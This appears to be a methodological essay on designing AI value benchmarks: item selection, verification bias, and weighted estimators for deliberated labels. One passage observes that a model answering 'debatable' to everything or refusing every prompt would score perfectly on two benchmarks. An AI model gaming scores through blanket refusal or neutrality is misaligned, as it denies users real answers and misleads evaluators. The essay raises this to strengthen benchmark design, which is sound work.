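If w is the share of contested items, A's lead over B is 10 − 20w percentage points, so the two models tie when half the items are contested. In MoralChoice, a set of scenarios by Scherrer and colleagues, 680 of the 1,367 scenarios are ambiguous, so A and B would both score about 75% on a benchmark with those proportions. The split reflects how many scenarios passed the researchers' checks, not how often such choices come up in life, and the researchers sensibly report results for ambiguous and unambiguous scenarios separately.

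If one model scores higher than another on both contested and high-consensus items, no mix of the two kinds can reverse their ranking. Reporting a separate score for each kind is therefore an easy safeguard, because it shows whether the mix could change the ranking.

Whether a benchmark is tilted also depends on the pool its designers say it represents. A benchmark made up entirely of public controversies isn't tilted if that is all they claim to cover. If they want it to represent the moral questions people ask chatbots, they need to find out how many of those questions are contested. They can't work that out from Gallup's list of 20 behaviours, because Gallup chose which behaviours to include.

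### When easy and hard items have different kinds of label

Scoring every item restores the mix but creates a double standard. In the earlier invented benchmark, deliberation would reverse the majority answer on 60 of the 200 flagged items and 24 of the 800 unflagged ones. Suppose one model always gives the majority answer from the survey, and another always gives the answer most people would give after deliberating.

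| Model | 200 flagged items (deliberated labels) | 800 unflagged items (survey labels) | All 1,000 items | All 1,000, if every item had a deliberated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the survey majority | 70% | 100% | 94.0% | 91.6% |
| Gives the deliberated answer | 100% | 97% | 97.6% | 100% |

The first model repeats the popular answer on every item, so its 30-point drop from the unflagged to the flagged items comes entirely from the change of standard. A reader would probably conclude instead that the model handles hard moral questions badly. The second model loses marks on 24 unflagged items for giving the answer that people would reach if they deliberated.

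The mixed labels also shrink the gap between the two models from 8.4 points to 3.6. If deliberation changed more than 60 of the 800 unflagged labels (7.5%), the model that repeats the survey would score higher, but only 3% of clear verdicts changed in the Dutch heart panel.

To separate difficulty from the change of standard, designers can score each model on the flagged items twice, once against the survey labels and once against the deliberated ones. This adds no cost, because every item already has a survey label. The first model would get 100% and 70%. The items are the same both times, so the 30-point difference can only come from the labels.

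### Differential verification bias

Medical researchers call this double standard differential verification bias. They evaluate a new test by comparing its results with those of a reference test, which they treat as the truth. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, the bias arises when a study uses two reference tests, one more accurate than the other, and the new test's result decides which one each person gets. In one of the police studies it reviews, laboratories tested blood for mescaline only when an officer had predicted mescaline, so the study had little chance of identifying users whom the officers missed.

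Hospitals often have good reasons to work this way. *Diagnostic value of C-reactive protein to rule out infectious complications* reviews studies of a blood test for infections after abdominal surgery. In most of them, doctors scanned patients with raised blood markers and watched the others for signs of trouble. Only one study scanned everybody. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of PIOPED, a study of lung scans for detecting blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 went on to have angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels that was the best available standard. For the other 74, the researchers accepted a period without evidence of a clot as proof that there had been none, so a scan that missed a small clot would have counted as correct if the clot dissolved unnoticed.

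A related problem, partial verification bias, arises when researchers leave out everyone who didn't get the better test. The equivalent in a benchmark is publishing only the deliberated items.

The medical parallel is closest when the designers want to evaluate how well their flagging rule finds the 84 labels that deliberation would change. Sensitivity is the share of those 84 that the rule flags, and specificity is the share of the other 916 that it does not flag.

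| What the designers do with the 800 unflagged items | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate over all of them | 60 of 84 (71%) | 776 of 916 (84.7%) |
| Leave them out of the calculation | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 140 (0%) |
| Assume that their survey labels are right | 60 of 60 (100%) | 800 of 940 (85.1%) |

In both designs that use less deliberation, the rule appears to catch every label that needs changing, but it misses 24. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes errors in the same directions. Leaving people out inflates sensitivity and lowers specificity, while using a worse reference test for negative results inflates both. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* adds that the direction of differential verification bias can vary, so a benchmark's error won't necessarily make the rule look better than it is.

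Watching a patient is a weak check, but it can still show that the blood test was wrong. Triage is worse in this respect because an unflagged item gets no check, since its label is the survey answer that kept it from being flagged. Medical reviewers call this incorporation, meaning that the test being evaluated is part of its own reference standard.

The parallel is looser for a model's score. A patient's result determines which reference test the patient gets, but a survey of people normally determines which label an item gets, regardless of the model's answer. The bias favours a model only to the extent that its answers match the survey's. It becomes direct if the tested model also flags the items, as in the earlier example where all of a model's apparent errors went back for review.

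Unlike angiography, deliberation doesn't reveal a physical fact, so if people would answer differently after a discussion, that doesn't prove their first answer wrong. *American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC Laboratory Medicine Best Practices* recommends that researchers without a true gold standard report "positive and negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. A value benchmark could similarly report "agreement with deliberated labels" instead of "accuracy".

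Statisticians have long worked on this problem. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* counts 51 methods for studies in which some people never get the gold standard. But a correction can be no more reliable than the evidence about missed cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, varied the number of missed cases in one simulated dataset from zero to four, and the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550, close to guessing, to 0.852. A benchmark team that finds only two or three changed labels in its audit sample would face the same instability.

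### Items that look divided by chance

Some flagged items really divide people, while others were flagged only because they drew an unusual handful of respondents. Average agreement on flagged items therefore tends to rise in a second survey, even without any discussion. This effect, regression to the mean, may also explain part of Chen and Zhang's results.

An earlier invented pool shows how large the effect can be. It has 800 items with a true 90/10 split and 200 with a true 70/30 split, and the rule flags any item with less than 80% agreement. Suppose thousands of new people then answer the flagged items alone, without a briefing or discussion.

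| Respondents per item in the first survey | Items flagged | Average agreement, first survey | Average agreement, second survey | Majority answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 153 | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| 25 | 188 | 68% | 73% | 2% |

With five respondents, an item is flagged only if they split 3 to 2, so every flagged item starts at 60% agreement. If the second round had been a large deliberation that changed nobody's mind, the designers would still have seen agreement rise by 18 points and about a fifth of the majority answers reverse, and they would naturally have credited the discussion. Most of the reversals would occur on 70/30 items where three of the first five respondents happened to hold the minority view.

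Average agreement on unflagged items moves in the opposite direction. With five respondents, it falls from 92% in the first survey to 87% in the second. A team that deliberates over some of these items as a check could easily conclude that the discussion had created doubt.

Items flagged by chance also obscure the difference between models. Of the 153 items flagged with five respondents, 65 are actually 90/10 items, on which model A does better than model B. Including them cuts B's lead on the flagged set from 10 points to about 1.5. With 25 respondents, B's lead is about 7 points.

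Comparing the flagged items' original survey answers with their deliberated labels can't isolate the effect of discussion, because those same answers were used to flag the items. A larger first survey removes most of this problem, and taking the "before" figure from answers that played no part in the flagging removes the rest. If the discussion group consists of new people, their private answers before the briefing can provide that figure. Alternatively, a control group can answer the items twice without deliberating, as one did at America in One Room.

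### How value benchmarks have chosen their items

Older value benchmarks mostly excluded disputed cases or separated them from clear ones. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples of everyday moral judgment. They wanted to test whether models knew what most people think, so they dropped examples on which their raters disagreed. MoralChoice, released in 2023, put clear and ambiguous scenarios in separate halves.

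Several newer benchmarks are designed to cover disputes. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, contains 986 value-sensitive prompts. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked chatbot responses to the prompts and rated or wrote criteria for a good response. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains 114,745 pairs of opposing prompts drawn from Wikipedia's coverage of controversies. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduces a "no-consensus" benchmark assembled from ten datasets, with questions that range from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recordings.

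| Benchmark | How an item gets in | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, everyday morality | Short scenarios: at least 4 of 5 raters agree. Long Reddit posts: at least 100 votes, with 95% on one side | How often a model predicts the shared judgment |
| MoralChoice, clear half | A majority of three annotators confirm that one action is clearly better | How likely a model is to choose that action |
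| MoralChoice, ambiguous half | Researchers write 100 dilemmas, a language model adds more, and the researchers review them | How uncertain and how consistent a model is |
| CoVal | The prompt relates to a principle in OpenAI's rules for model behaviour that could count as subjective | How far a response meets the participants' criteria |
| VAL-Bench | A Wikipedia section has a heading such as "Criticism", and a language model judges the issue divisive | Whether a model keeps its position when asked to argue each side |
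| No-consensus benchmark | Where suitable human answers exist, at most 70% chose the top answer. Elsewhere, the dataset's subject decides | How often a model stays neutral |

A high score on ETHICS is evidence that a model knows the moral judgments that English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain widely share. The score doesn't measure how the model judges mercy killing or capital punishment, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoided. They collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which the votes split between 40% and 60%, but used them only to test whether a model's uncertainty could be used to distinguish disputed posts from clear ones, and the best model reached an AUROC of 0.69. Some disputed items probably got into the main set too, since five raters will pass an item on which people split 70/30 more than half the time.

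It is less certain that the three newer benchmarks contain real disputes than their descriptions suggest, because few of their questions were selected using measured disagreement. Radharapu and colleagues had human answers for only four of their ten datasets. Two of those four had 25 annotators per question, and with that few, a question with 80% agreement would still count as contested under the 70% rule about 11% of the time. Other questions count as contested because of their subject, such as whether Adam and Eve were real people. The researchers acknowledge that labelling whole datasets this way may be too coarse, since people can disagree about whether a particular question is open.

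CoVal's selection by principle has a similar weakness. One of its prompts comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The topic is sensitive, but many people would probably agree on how a chatbot should respond. VAL-Bench uses a language model to identify what divides society, and the model's outputs were not checked against a survey of people.

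How the items and participants were selected limits what the scores can show. Hitzig and colleagues say that their sample can't support strong claims about how people in general would respond. They also warn that where preferences are split, a low score may not reflect a failure of the model, because the participants' preferences provide no single stable target. The shorter version of their dataset keeps only about four highly rated and mutually compatible criteria per prompt. The topics were chosen for disagreement, but this filtering removes much of it, which makes a model easier to score but favours the dominant views among the participants.

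VAL-Bench has no human labels, so it avoids the double standard of mixing survey and deliberated labels, but it can't measure whether a model agrees with people. Its scores still depend on the choice of issues. Gupta and colleagues had a language model rate each issue from 1 to 5 for relevance to society, and the tested models were generally more consistent on issues with higher ratings. A version with more arguments about film remasters and fewer about civil rights would probably have given the same models lower scores.

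Selecting only disputes creates another weakness in two of these benchmarks. A model that answers "debatable" to everything would get a perfect neutrality score on the benchmark from Radharapu and colleagues. On VAL-Bench, a model that refuses both prompts in a pair gets full marks for that pair, so a model that refused everything would score 100. Neither score distinguishes a model that recognises a real dispute from one that never takes a position. Even a benchmark devoted to hard cases therefore needs some high-consensus items as a control. These would expose the difference, because "debatable" is a poor answer to whether a driver should run over a pedestrian.

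### The case for a benchmark of hard cases

Benchmark designers may reasonably want this tilt. If every good model matches people on nearly all the clear items, as the models that Russo and colleagues tested largely did, those items add cost without showing which model is better.

MoralChoice gives this argument some support. Most of its 28 models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios, and the main exceptions were the smallest models. In ambiguous scenarios, the preferences of GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had pairwise correlations of at least 0.75. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second group, made up of open-source models and two from AI21. Testing only the clear scenarios would have hidden most of this division. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the groupings are out of date.

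Clear items can still reveal faults in models. At least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to fake a foul in a basketball game, and at least seven preferred to deal themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck. A benchmark limited to contested items would have missed both faults, because people largely agree that cheating is wrong.

Counting the people who disagree with an answer suggests that errors matter more on clear items than on contested ones, although designers might argue the opposite. A chatbot that calls doctor-assisted suicide wrong disagrees with 49% of Gallup's respondents, while one that calls extramarital affairs acceptable disagrees with the great majority. Some of the worst possible mistakes, such as choosing to hit the pedestrian, also occur on clear items.

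The argument for focusing on contested questions is stronger if the worry is that a model will influence people's opinions. A chatbot that approves of affairs is unlikely to change the minds of people who already reject them. On a question that splits the public, many users may be undecided, and a model that always leans the same way could shift opinion across millions of conversations. A team concerned about that has good reason to spend its whole budget on contested questions.

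A benchmark of hard cases is therefore legitimate if its name and headline score make clear what it measures. The score could be labeled "Agreement with deliberated opinion on 200 contested items", for example. If it is labeled "Human values score: 70%", readers will take it for a statement about moral questions in general.

### Does selecting items change which model wins?

ETHICS contains a real example of a reversal. Besides the ordinary test set, Hendrycks and colleagues built a "Hard Test" by adversarial filtering. They repeatedly trained two small language models on 80% of the candidate examples, tested them on the rest, and kept the examples with the largest errors. The table gives scores in percent, first averaged over the five parts of ETHICS and then for the part on everyday morality, where guessing would score 50.

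| Model | Average, ordinary test | Average, Hard Test | Everyday morality, ordinary test | Everyday morality, Hard Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 39.3 | 32.3 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| BERT-base | 51.6 | 24.0 | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| BERT-large | 56.1 | 27.7 | 88.5 | 51.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0 | 44.1 | 90.4 | 63.4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 71.0 | 47.9 | 85.1 | 59.0 |

On average, GPT-3 rises from last place on the ordinary test to third on the Hard Test, and on everyday morality it rises from last to first. These models are obsolete, but the result shows that selection can change how models rank on moral questions.

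The two small models that chose the hard items were compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so they probably favored items that BERT was especially likely to get wrong too. That would explain why BERT-base did slightly worse than guessing on everyday morality, and it suggests that harder items don't necessarily make a better test. GPT-3 was a different kind of model and had seen only a few examples in its prompt, whereas the others had trained on the dataset and could have picked up the same misleading cues as the two small models. The ordinary test set also exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers drew it from what remained after removing the hardest examples.

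The average scores also keep their order unless the benchmark tilts heavily toward hard items. If a benchmark mixed the two test sets, GPT-3 would overtake BERT-base once hard items made up about 60% of it, and BERT-large at about 79%. ALBERT and RoBERTa would keep the top two places in any mix.

These examples were hard only for models, since the human raters had largely agreed on the answers. Evidence on disputed items comes from Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models acting as judges. The models' scores followed human ratings less closely on the responses that people disagreed about most.

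Part of that drop may be statistical. When people disagree strongly, average ratings tend to bunch towards the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation for a model to track. The correlation can then fall even if the model's ratings are as accurate as before. Whatever the cause, lower scores for models in general, including those in *WhoSaidIt*, don't imply that the models' ranking changes.

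Jha's comparison of annotator pools suggests the opposite, because both pools' labels ranked the chatbots in the same order. However, only the labels changed in that comparison, not the items.

None of these studies ranks models on contested moral items with deliberated labels, so it is unknown how often triage would change a ranking. A benchmark team could find out by scoring the same models on its contested items and on an equally large random sample from the pool, using survey labels for both so that only the selection differs. It could then resample the items in each set to check whether any difference in rank is larger than chance would produce.

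## How should deliberations be divided, and how can the score be corrected?

A benchmark team should send some randomly chosen unflagged items to deliberation, then weight the results by each kind of item's share of the pool. How many unflagged items to send depends on the team's purpose. A team that wants to correct as many labels as possible should deliberate almost entirely on flagged items, but one that wants an accurate overall score in the invented benchmark of 1,000 items should spend slightly more than half its budget on unflagged ones.

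The methods come from survey statistics, and several research groups have recently applied them to AI evaluation. None of the studies described here used deliberated moral labels, so their results carry over to value benchmarks only by analogy.

### A known chance for every item

The team first lists the item pool and divides it into strata, which are groups that it will sample at different rates. Here the strata are the 200 flagged items and the 800 unflagged ones. Every item needs a known, nonzero inclusion probability.

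Suppose the team randomly draws 88 of the 200 flagged items and 112 of the 800 unflagged items for deliberation. The 112 unflagged items are the audit sample. A flagged item's inclusion probability is 0.44, and an unflagged item's is 0.14. Inverse-probability weighting weights each deliberated item by 1 divided by its inclusion probability. Each flagged item therefore counts 2.27 times, and each unflagged item counts 7.14 times because it represents itself and about six others that nobody discussed.

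The draw has to be random. If team members choose unflagged items that look doubtful, they will probably find more changed labels than usual, and the weights will multiply the exaggeration. The team can still give doubtful items extra attention by putting them in a separate stratum. Suppose experts shortlist 100 unflagged items that may depend on a fact, and the shortlist contains half of the 24 unflagged labels that deliberation would change. Sampling the shortlist at a higher rate would then make the overall score slightly more precise, and the weights would keep it unbiased.

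### Calculating the score

Suppose a model matches the survey label on 140 of the 200 flagged items and 720 of the 800 unflagged ones, or 86% overall. Among the items that were deliberated, it matches the new label on 56 of 88 flagged items and 100 of 112 unflagged ones.

The raw match rate on deliberated items is 156 out of 200, or 78%. This is too low, because flagged items make up 44% of the sample but only 20% of the pool. The stratified estimator restores the proportions:

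score = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the pool × match rate on its deliberated items)

= 0.2 × 63.6% + 0.8 × 89.3% = 84.2%

Adding up the inverse-probability weights of the matched items and dividing by 1,000 gives the same answer.

This estimate makes no use of the survey labels on the 800 items that nobody deliberated over. The difference estimator starts from those labels and adds a correction:

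score = match rate with survey labels on all items + sum over strata of (stratum's share × average correction)

An item's correction is +1 if the model matches only the deliberated label, −1 if it matches only the survey label, and 0 otherwise. Suppose deliberation changed 26 of the 88 flagged labels, and the model gained a match on 10 and lost one on 16. The average correction is −6/88, or −6.8 points. Deliberation also changed 3 of the 112 unflagged labels, with one gain and two losses, for an average of −0.9 points. So

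score = 86.0 + 0.2 × (−6.8) + 0.8 × (−0.9) = 83.9%

The same method works for benchmarks that compare shares of answers. The correction for an item is then the model's gap from the deliberated distribution minus its gap from the survey distribution. This correction is rarely exactly zero, because deliberation can shift the shares without changing the majority.

### Why the survey labels help, and when they don't

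The two estimates differ in their standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from which items happened to be drawn. For the difference estimator, the squared standard error is

sum over strata of share² × S² × (1/n − 1/N)

where n is the number of items deliberated in the stratum, N is the number of items in it, and S is the standard deviation of the corrections. For the stratified estimator, S is the standard deviation of the matches themselves.

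For a model that matches 70% of flagged items and 90% of unflagged ones under both kinds of label, the 88/112 split gives the stratified estimator a standard error of about 2.2 points and the difference estimator about 1.5. The gain comes entirely from the unflagged items, where deliberation changes few survey labels and most corrections are zero. On the flagged items alone, the difference estimator has a larger standard error (4.4 points against 3.7), because deliberation changes 30% of their labels.

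Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, observed the same problem with real data. They estimated one language model's accuracy on 34 types of task by grading a tenth of 9,324 questions, and used earlier models' performance on the same questions as a proxy for grades. The typical error was 8.2 points without any correction. Correcting with a single weak model's answers raised it to about 10.5, while correcting with the share of many earlier models that had answered correctly lowered it to 7.4.

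The remedy is to multiply the easily collected information by a slope that shrinks when the information is poor. In the invented example, the best slopes would be about 0.3 for flagged items and 0.8 for unflagged ones, which would lower the overall standard error to about 1.4. In Kawano and colleagues' test, a fitted slope brought the error with weak predictors back to about 8 points.

Corrections can also add very little. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that even the best possible linear correction reduced the average squared error by only 1% to 5% in their main tests. But they had already sorted the items into ten strata by the same automatic score that the correction used. A triage design sorts items by how much respondents agree, which doesn't show whether a given model matches them, so a correction using the survey labels can reduce the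 error more.

### An old method with a new name

Machine-learning researchers know the difference estimator as prediction-powered inference (PPI), a name that dates from 2023, and use it to combine many model predictions with a few human labels. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula for an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. The version with an adjustable slope is also an existing survey method, the generalized regression estimator.

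In a value benchmark, the survey label replaces the model's prediction, and the deliberated label replaces the human label. The method works even if survey labels are wrong, as long as the team can measure how far they are from the deliberated labels on a random sample of items.

Survey statisticians call the broader arrangement two-phase sampling, or double sampling, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also makes this connection. Researchers take an easy measurement on a large sample and a more demanding one on part of it. The standard error of 1.5 points covers only the choice of items for deliberation. If the 1,000 items are themselves a random sample from a much larger pool, the uncertainty from drawing them raises the standard error to about 1.9 points.

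Mozer also warns against calculating one correction for everybody. In a medical or educational trial, if a model's scoring errors differ between the treated and untreated groups, a shared correction gives the wrong difference between the groups, no matter how many labels researchers collect. The equivalent mistake in a benchmark would be applying one model's correction to the rest. When deliberation changes a label, a model that repeats the survey majority loses a match and a model that gives the deliberated answer gains one. Each model therefore needs its own correction in each stratum. This takes no extra deliberation, because the same new labels can be used for every model.

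### How to divide 200 deliberations

If the aim is to correct labels, the whole budget should go to the flagged items. As calculated earlier, this finds about 60 of the 84 labels that deliberation would change and misses the other 24.

If the aim is to measure a model's overall score, the team needs Neyman allocation, a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

n for a stratum = total budget × (N × S) / (sum of N × S over all strata)

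A stratum gets more deliberations if it is large or if its corrections vary a lot. When a yes/no label changes, the model's result on that item goes up or down by 1. If gains and losses roughly balance, S is the square root of the share of labels that change, which is √0.30, or 0.55, for flagged items and √0.03, or 0.17, for unflagged ones. N × S is about 110 for the flagged items and 139 for the unflagged ones, so the budget divides into 88 deliberations for flagged items and 112 for unflagged ones.

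| Flagged / unflagged items deliberated | Changed labels found | Standard error of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 / 0 | 60 | Unknown, and the score may be off by up to 2.4 points |
| 150 / 50 | 47 | 2.0 points |
| 120 / 80 | 38 | 1.6 points |
| 88 / 112 (Neyman) | 30 | 1.5 points |
| 40 / 160 (same rate in both strata) | 17 | 1.8 points |

These figures account for the team deliberating over a large part of each stratum. A simpler formula without this adjustment would give 1.75 points for the Neyman split.

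The top row has no standard error because nothing was measured on the unflagged items. The worst case is the earlier model that repeats the survey majority. It scored 94.0% instead of 91.6%.

The best split for correcting labels is therefore different from the best split for measuring models. Moving from 88/112 to 120/80 finds about eight more changed labels and adds only 0.1 points to the standard error. For a team that plans to release both a leaderboard and labels for others to use, a compromise such as 120/80 is a good choice.

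### When the guess about unflagged items is wrong

The Neyman split depends on how many unflagged labels would change, which the team doesn't know in advance. If only 0.5% would change, S falls to 0.07 and about two thirds of the budget (132 deliberations) should go to flagged items. A team that adopts this split when the true rate is 3% ends up with a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 1.5. That increase is small, but the team may also overstate its precision if none of the few unflagged labels it checks change.

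Liu and colleagues show that allocating human labels by how uncertain an automatic judge appears can increase error when the judge is wrongly confident. They used 19 question-answering systems for which people had already judged all 1,000 answers, and simulated collecting only 250 judgments per system. This allocation lowered the average squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the judge gave one group of answers scores close to 1, so the rule cut that group's human labels from 25 to five, although people had rejected 23% of those answers. The same mistake is easy to make with high-consensus items, because near-unanimous survey answers make further checking seem unnecessary.

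For all 19 systems in the same study, splits learned from a small pilot did worse than splits based on the automatic scores. Averaging the two kinds of split beat the score-based one for 17 systems, but the 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Pilot results would be even less reliable for unflagged items in a value benchmark, because 50 deliberations would produce only one or two changed labels if the rate of change is 3%.

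Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the same sampling rate in every stratum and departing from it only with good evidence. For the invented benchmark, that means 40 flagged and 160 unflagged items. A split halfway between this and the Neyman split, with 64 flagged and 136 unflagged items, has a standard error of about 1.6 points and protects better than the Neyman split against surprises among the unflagged items.

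Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) reached a similar view in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, using simulations of essay scoring. Dividing the essays into strata helped most when the automatic scorer was too generous in some strata and too harsh in others. Sampling more from the strata where its errors varied more helped further, mainly when budgets were small. When the errors had no such pattern, stratifying did almost no harm. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, likewise expect stratifying to help when an automatic rater is more reliable on some kinds of item than on others. Survey labels should meet this condition if deliberation overturns contested labels much more often than settled ones.

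### If the aim is to rank models

Accurate scores for each model don't guarantee an accurate ranking. In Liu and colleagues' test, the uncertainty-based allocation made most systems' scores more accurate but picked the true best system less often than equal sampling rates did. With 250 labels per system, it picked the best system 97.2% of the time, against 99.1% for equal rates. With 100 labels per system, the figures were 85.8% and 89.9%.

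The gap between two models' scores depends only on items where their answers differ, because a new label on any other item raises or lowers both scores together. When the models disagree, a changed label takes a match from one and gives it to the other. Designers who mainly want a ranking should calculate the correction for the gap directly, using the same deliberated items for both models. They could also sample more heavily where the models disagree, as long as every other item keeps a known chance of selection. The weights then prevent the distortion that arose earlier when only one model's apparent mistakes were reviewed.

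### What an audit can prove

Suppose a team audits a random sample of 50 of the 800 unflagged items and deliberation changes none of the labels. This result rules out only rates of change above about 6%. If the true rate were nearly 6%, or about 45 of the 800 items, a sample of 50 would still contain no changed labels about 5% of the time. At the assumed rate of 3%, 24 labels would be wrong by the deliberated standard, and about one audit in five would find none of them.

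The range narrows slowly as the audit grows. Finding no changed labels among 112 items would rule out change rates above about 2.4%. Finding three, as in the worked example, is compatible with anything from about 5 to nearly 60 changed labels in the whole stratum.

An audit also can't show which of the remaining labels are wrong. It can still correct a model's score, because that requires only an estimate of the wrong labels' overall effect. This correction doesn't help anyone who uses the labels individually, for instance to train a model. If an audit finds many changes, the team should look for what the changed items have in common, revise the flagging rule and draw a new audit sample from the items that remain unflagged.

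### Random samples against selected subsets

Some evaluation researchers would object that random sampling wastes effort on uninformative items. There is good evidence for choosing items deliberately when the goal is a ranking. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analyzed six safety benchmarks with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. Wherever a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark was attainable, small sets of the most informative items reached it with at least 80% fewer responses.

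Spagliardi and colleagues test whether a subset of items puts models in the right order, but a subset that does so can still misrepresent how often the models behave safely. On one of the six benchmarks, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%. The items that separate those models are, by design, unlike most of the benchmark. Their method also takes the existing labels as given, whereas triage is used because some labels may need to change.

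Even for rankings, selected subsets lose their advantage over random ones as the budget grows. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared several selection methods with random sampling on knowledge and reasoning tests. With only 10 questions, the best method did better than random sampling, but no method could reliably order two models 3.5 points apart on the MMLU-Pro test. Ordering models with similar scores often took about 250 questions, and by then random sampling did about as well as the selection methods. A budget of 200 deliberations is close to that size.

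Selection does the most harm when it is related to the result and nobody corrects for it. Kawano and colleagues showed this with 68,371 chatbot responses rated by users for satisfaction. They drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then treated the samples as random. The estimates were biased, and larger samples only narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value. PPI also failed, because the labelled responses no longer represented the errors in the full set.

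A benchmark that publishes only its flagged items is in a similar position, but its team has the advantage of having written the flagging rule. The team therefore knows how it selected the items and can add an audit sample to cover the rest. Kawano and colleagues point out that people monitoring a deployed chatbot often don't know how conversations were selected, since complaints or a reviewer's attention may determine which ones anyone checks.

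### A precedent from chest X-rays

Medical AI researchers have already combined deliberated labels with population weights. In *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019) tested models that detect four conditions, including collapsed lungs and fractures. Because these conditions are uncommon, the researchers included more X-rays showing them than a random sample would contain. They then used inverse-probability weights to estimate how the models would perform on the hospital network's ordinary mix of patients. The adjusted AUROC ranged from 0.72 for nodules and masses to 0.95 for collapsed lungs.

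The reference labels came from something close to a deliberation. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) explains that three radiologists reviewed every test image and settled their disagreements in an online discussion, which was anonymous so that seniority or personality would have less influence. The discussions often confirmed a difficult finding that only one of the three had noticed at first.

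The study also shows why the mix of cases matters. The radiologists compared with the models detected about 79% of collapsed lungs in one set of images and only 52% in another. Steiner and Shetty take this to mean that the second set was harder. Anyone comparing two models tested on different sets could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in skill.

The score is harder to correct in a triage benchmark than in the X-ray study. Every X-ray in the test set had a label from the panel, so the weights had to correct only the mix of cases. Correcting a triage benchmark also requires estimating how deliberation would have affected the items that didn't receive it.

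### What weighting cannot repair

The weights make the sample represent the pool, but not anything beyond it. If all 1,000 items come from an English-language forum about family quarrels, even a perfectly weighted score describes only family quarrels on that forum. If the team refuses to send an item to deliberation, perhaps because the topic is too distressing for a group, that item has an inclusion probability of zero, and weighting can't correct for its absence. The team should remove such items from the pool it claims to cover and report their survey scores separately.

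Very small inclusion probabilities also make the score noisy. If the team audits only 10 of the 800 unflagged items, each one gets a weight of 80, and a single changed label moves the overall score by 8 points. With 112 audited items, it moves the score by 0.7 points. Capping the weights would reduce the noise but reintroduce some bias, so a larger audit is better.

The planned probability that an item is deliberated also has to match the actual probability. Groups run out of time and may well skip the hardest items. If moderators randomize the order, the skipped items are at least a random selection. Mixing flagged and unflagged items in each session without telling anyone which are which also helps, because a moderator who believes an item is settled may cut its discussion short.

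All the standard errors above are calculated as if the deliberated label were fixed, but another group might have reached a different answer. When one group discusses ten items, a forceful member or a slanted briefing can push all ten labels the same way, and the formula will understate the uncertainty. The team should assign items to groups at random and give some items to two or more groups, so it can measure the variation between groups and add it to the standard error.

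### What to report for each stratum

A single corrected score doesn't show how much evidence supports each part of it. The table shows what a benchmark should publish for every stratum, with the invented model from this section as an example.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the pool | 200 | 800 |
| Items deliberated | 88 | 112 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Labels that deliberation changed | 26 (30%) | 3 (2.7%) |
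| 95% interval for the share of labels that would change | 22% to 37% | 0.6% to 7.6% |
| Score against survey labels, all items | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Average correction | −6.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Standard error of the correction | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Corrected score | 63.2% | 89.1% |

The team should report the overall score of 83.9% alongside these figures, with its standard error of 1.4 points estimated from this sample. It should also report the definition of the pool, the flagging rule and the number of groups that discussed each item. If the team also releases both labels for every deliberated item, others can calculate the correction for models built after the deliberations.
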